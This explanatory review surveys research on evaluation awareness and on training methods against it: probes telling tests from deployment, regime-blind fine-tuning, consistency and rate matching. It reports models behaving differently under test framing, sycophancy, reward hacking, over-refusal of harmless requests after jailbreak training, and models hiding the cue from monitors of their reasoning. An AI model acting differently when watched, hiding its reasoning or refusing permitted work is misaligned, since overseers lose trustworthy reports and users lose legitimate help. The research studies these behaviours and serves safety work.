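A model's ability to distinguish tests from deployment is usually called evaluation awareness. Researchers often look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal features. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that the best probe of a 70-billion-parameter model separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC of 0.83. They also found that a similar probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four sets for testing deception as test-like, depending on the set.

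Other open models give similar results. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, report an AUC above 0.7 in at least one layer of each of the six models they examined. In the two models whose earlier versions they could check, the distinction between tests and use was present even before instruction training. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of it. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested three sizes of Gemma 2 and found that the AUC fell from 0.76 in the smallest to 0.59 in the largest. Manek also cautions that a probe measures whether information is readable, not whether the model uses it.

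Some evidence suggests that framing affects behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave one model 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented the same task as real or as hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% under the real framing to 10.7% under the hypothetical one, but ambiguous answers replaced most of them, and clear compliance hardly changed. Across 35 models, compliance with harmful requests averaged 18.0% without any framing. It fell to similar levels when the prompt called the situation real (12.2%) and when it mentioned a grader (13.2%).

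The main objection to the probe results is that tests and ordinary messages look different, so a probe may detect only the format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a standard probe on benchmark questions and chat messages, then applied it to chat messages rewritten in the benchmark format. The probe labelled 94.5% of these rewritten messages as tests, and it missed every test prompt written in a conversational style. When the training data included tests and chat messages in both formats, the probe labelled 7.2% of the rewritten messages as tests and recognised all of the conversational test prompts.

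This is strong evidence against the standard probes, but it doesn't settle whether models represent the setting itself. The conversational test prompts all came from one collection of dialogues, so the improved probe may have learned to recognise that collection. Devbunova also tested only linear probes on a single model. When Nayan and colleagues asked models to classify the same prompts directly, the best AUC was 0.62, compared with 0.71 on an earlier set where format and setting were related. However, Nayan and colleagues also report probes that kept an AUC above 0.98 when prompts were rewritten in ways that pushed the models' own classifications below chance.

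Confusing format with setting also affects invariance training. A discriminator trained on benchmark questions and chat messages would penalise the model for representing the format, which the model needs in order to respond correctly, for instance by answering with one of four letters.

### Regime-blind fine-tuning

Santos-Grueiro avoids that problem by training on pairs of prompts that differ only in one cue. The method, regime-blind fine-tuning, is domain-adversarial training by gradient reversal and treats the setting ("regime") as the domain. The discriminator is a small network that takes as input the features from the model's last block at the end of the prompt.

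The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two open models, with three constructed failures. In each one, a cue in the prompt stands in for the difference between testing and deployment:

- The model agrees with a false scientific claim for one type of user but not for another.
- It writes insecure code when the prompt mentions one year, but not when it mentions another.
- It reveals a memorised string when the prompt indicates privileged access.

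A fixed prompt checks whether each failure still occurs. A related prompt measures utility, meaning whether the model still produces a true statement, normal code or a safe response. Santos-Grueiro raised λ steadily from zero during a short training run to see when the failure stopped. The same fine-tuning without the penalty did not stop the failures.

| Failure | Model | Did it stop? | Did the discriminator fall to chance? | What happened as λ rose |
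|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | Qwen | Yes | Yes | The discriminator reached chance long before the failure stopped |
| False claim | Llama | Yes | Only at higher λ | The failure stopped, then returned |
| Insecure code | Qwen | No | No | No effect |
| Insecure code | Llama | Yes | No | The failure stopped, then returned |
| Leaked string | Qwen | Yes | Yes | Both changed together |
| Leaked string | Llama | Yes | No | The failure stopped, returned and stopped again |

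In five of the six cases, the failure stopped at some value of λ with no measured loss of utility. But only the leak in Qwen followed the pattern the theory suggests, in which the failure stops as the discriminator's accuracy falls to chance. The failure also sometimes continued after the discriminator had fallen to chance, which is less surprising because a discriminator can miss a lot of information. When the failure stopped while the cue was still readable, training had presumably disrupted how the model used the cue without removing it. Santos-Grueiro suggests that failures returned at higher λ because the model had begun to encode the cue differently.

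A developer therefore could not assume that a larger λ is safer, or that the failure is gone when the discriminator performs at chance. The right λ also differed between models. For the false claim, the failure stopped near λ = 1 in Qwen but near 0.375 in Llama, where it later returned.

These results come from a single-author preprint, and its evidence is thin. The utility check would miss most kinds of damage to a model, and in Llama the label loss became unstable at the highest λ in the leak experiment. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For the false claim in Qwen, it lists 0.06 as a representative λ for follow-up training at a fixed strength, far below the value at which the failure stopped. The experiments also don't test Santos-Grueiro's argument that the method could work against cues nobody has identified because it targets information about the setting in general. The training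 pairs contained the cue that caused each failure.

Invariance also doesn't determine which behaviour the model learns. A model that agreed with the false claim for every user would be just as invariant as one that never did, so the choice between them has to come from the label loss.

### Training for the same answer

Consistency training makes this choice explicit by treating one version of each prompt as the reference. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods that pair a clean prompt with a wrapped one, which adds an irrelevant cue such as the user's preference for a wrong answer.

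The first, which Chua and co-authors introduced, matches answers. The model responds to the clean prompt, and the researchers then fine-tune it to give the same response to the wrapped prompt. The second matches internal features instead:

loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

Here h denotes the features of the model being trained, and h₀ denotes the features of the original model. The average covers all layers and the shared text at the end of both prompts. Neither method needs a discriminator or a human-written answer.

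Both methods reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken view. When users suggested wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, Gemma 2 27B avoided the suggestion 70.4% of the time before training, 80.0% after answer matching and 82.4% after feature matching. Its accuracy on the unmodified questions also rose by one or two points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, rising from 86.0% to 89.2% with answer matching and 86.7% with feature matching, and its accuracy fell by one to three points.

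The second task was to resist jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in other text to get the model to answer it. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Requests answered | Before training | Answer matching | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Harmful (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
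| Harmless (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Answer matching nearly eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The two harmless sets are small, with 86 and 105 prompts. Every prompt was chosen because it looks harmful, so ordinary users would see far fewer unnecessary refusals. The increase in unnecessary refusals also varied by model. In Gemma 3 27B, answer matching reduced successful ClearHarm attacks from 76.4% to 11.0%. The share of harmless requests it answered stayed at 93.0% on XSTest and fell from 97.1% to 89.4% on WildJailbreak.

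The training examples probably explain part of the increase in refusals of harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, so every target response was a refusal. Refusing more often in general was an easy way to reduce the loss. They expect adding harmless requests to the training data would help.

In a sycophancy experiment with Gemma 3 4B, answer matching made the model's answers more consistent, even though it moved the features of the clean and wrapped prompts further apart. Invariant features are therefore only one way to get consistent behaviour.

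The response to a clean prompt never mentions the cue, so matching whole answers also trains the model not to mention it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that after answer matching, both models they tested were less likely to mention the cue in responses where it had changed their answer. This would have made the remaining failures harder to spot for anyone monitoring the model's written reasoning.

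Their alternative matches only how often a behaviour occurs. If p is the rate with the cue and p₀ the rate without it, each response to the cued prompt earns the reward

−(p − p₀) × (T − p)

where T is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if not. Suppose a model picks the suggested answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. Picking the suggested answer then earns −0.21 and any other answer earns +0.14, whatever the response says about the cue.

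Rate matching reduced the influence of kinds of cue not seen in training in both models, while answer matching did so in only one. Rate matching also mostly preserved how often the models mentioned the cue, though one model mentioned the trained cue less often. It needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for answer matching, but the model had to generate 256 responses to each question.

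Consistency training can also reinforce bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods, including answer matching and feature matching, to 108 models that they had fine-tuned to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score it. But they usually increased sycophancy, and only 12% to 42% of runs reduced it, depending on the method. Africa and Mani argue that training a model to respond consistently across versions of a prompt strengthens whatever behaviour is already stable across them. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods assume the model behaves well on the clean prompt, and could otherwise make it consistently unsafe.

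### Why the prompts need to match

Safety tests contain far more harmful requests than ordinary use does. Suppose they make up 50% of requests in a test and 1% in deployment. If a model's features had the same distribution in both settings, its joint error would be at least 49% by the base-rate bound. It would have to answer harmful requests in the test, refuse harmless ones in deployment, or both.

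Matched pairs avoid this conflict. If every request appears once in each setting, the share of harmful requests is the same in both and the bound is zero. Information about whether a request is harmful then doesn't help a discriminator identify the setting, so the penalty doesn't push the model to discard it. Comparing the two versions of each request directly, as feature matching does, also prevents the model from aligning harmful requests in one setting with harmless ones in the other.

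Good pairs are hard to make because rewriting a prompt can change more than intended. Some of Devbunova's automatic rewrites accidentally included answers to the questions. After Devbunova removed these, the share of rewritten prompts that the standard probe labelled as tests rose from 55–70% to about 94%.

In other cases, nobody can write a clean version because the cue has no single phrase to delete. Imran and colleagues point out that it may be spread across the whole text. Rate matching can handle this in principle by comparing related prompts with one another instead of with a clean one. But the prompts must still call for the behaviour equally often, so matching refusal rates between a safety test and ordinary traffic would bring back the base-rate problem.

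### When context should change the answer

Whoever builds a matched pair has to judge that the difference between its two prompts shouldn't affect the response. For many differences, that judgement is wrong. A question about medicine may need one answer for an adult and another for a child. An assistant should show personnel records to an authorised manager and withhold them from everyone else. If the model's features don't encode the user's permissions, it has to treat all these users alike, so it will either refuse the manager or show the records to people who shouldn't see them.

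The distinction is often less obvious. In one of Africa and Mani's training pairs, a user asks whether to do anything with a small emergency fund. The wrapped version adds that the user will accept significant risks for higher returns, and training teaches the model to respond as if the user hadn't said this. This protects the user if the model would otherwise recommend risking the fund, but a good adviser would probably respond to the remark, if only to explain why emergency savings should stay safe.

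The best response may differ even when the facts are the same. In another of their pairs, the task is to find the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the wrapped version, the user proposes 14 and asks whether that is right. The correct number is 7 in both cases, but repeating the response to the clean prompt wouldn't tell the user that 14 is wrong. Rate matching could require the model to give the correct number equally often in both versions and leave it free to address the mistake.

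Sometimes the difference between testing and use should affect what a model does. A coding assistant may reasonably delete every record in a practice database when asked to try out a script, but it should check before doing the same to a live one. Training it to ignore that difference would make it either reckless with real data or needlessly cautious in tests.
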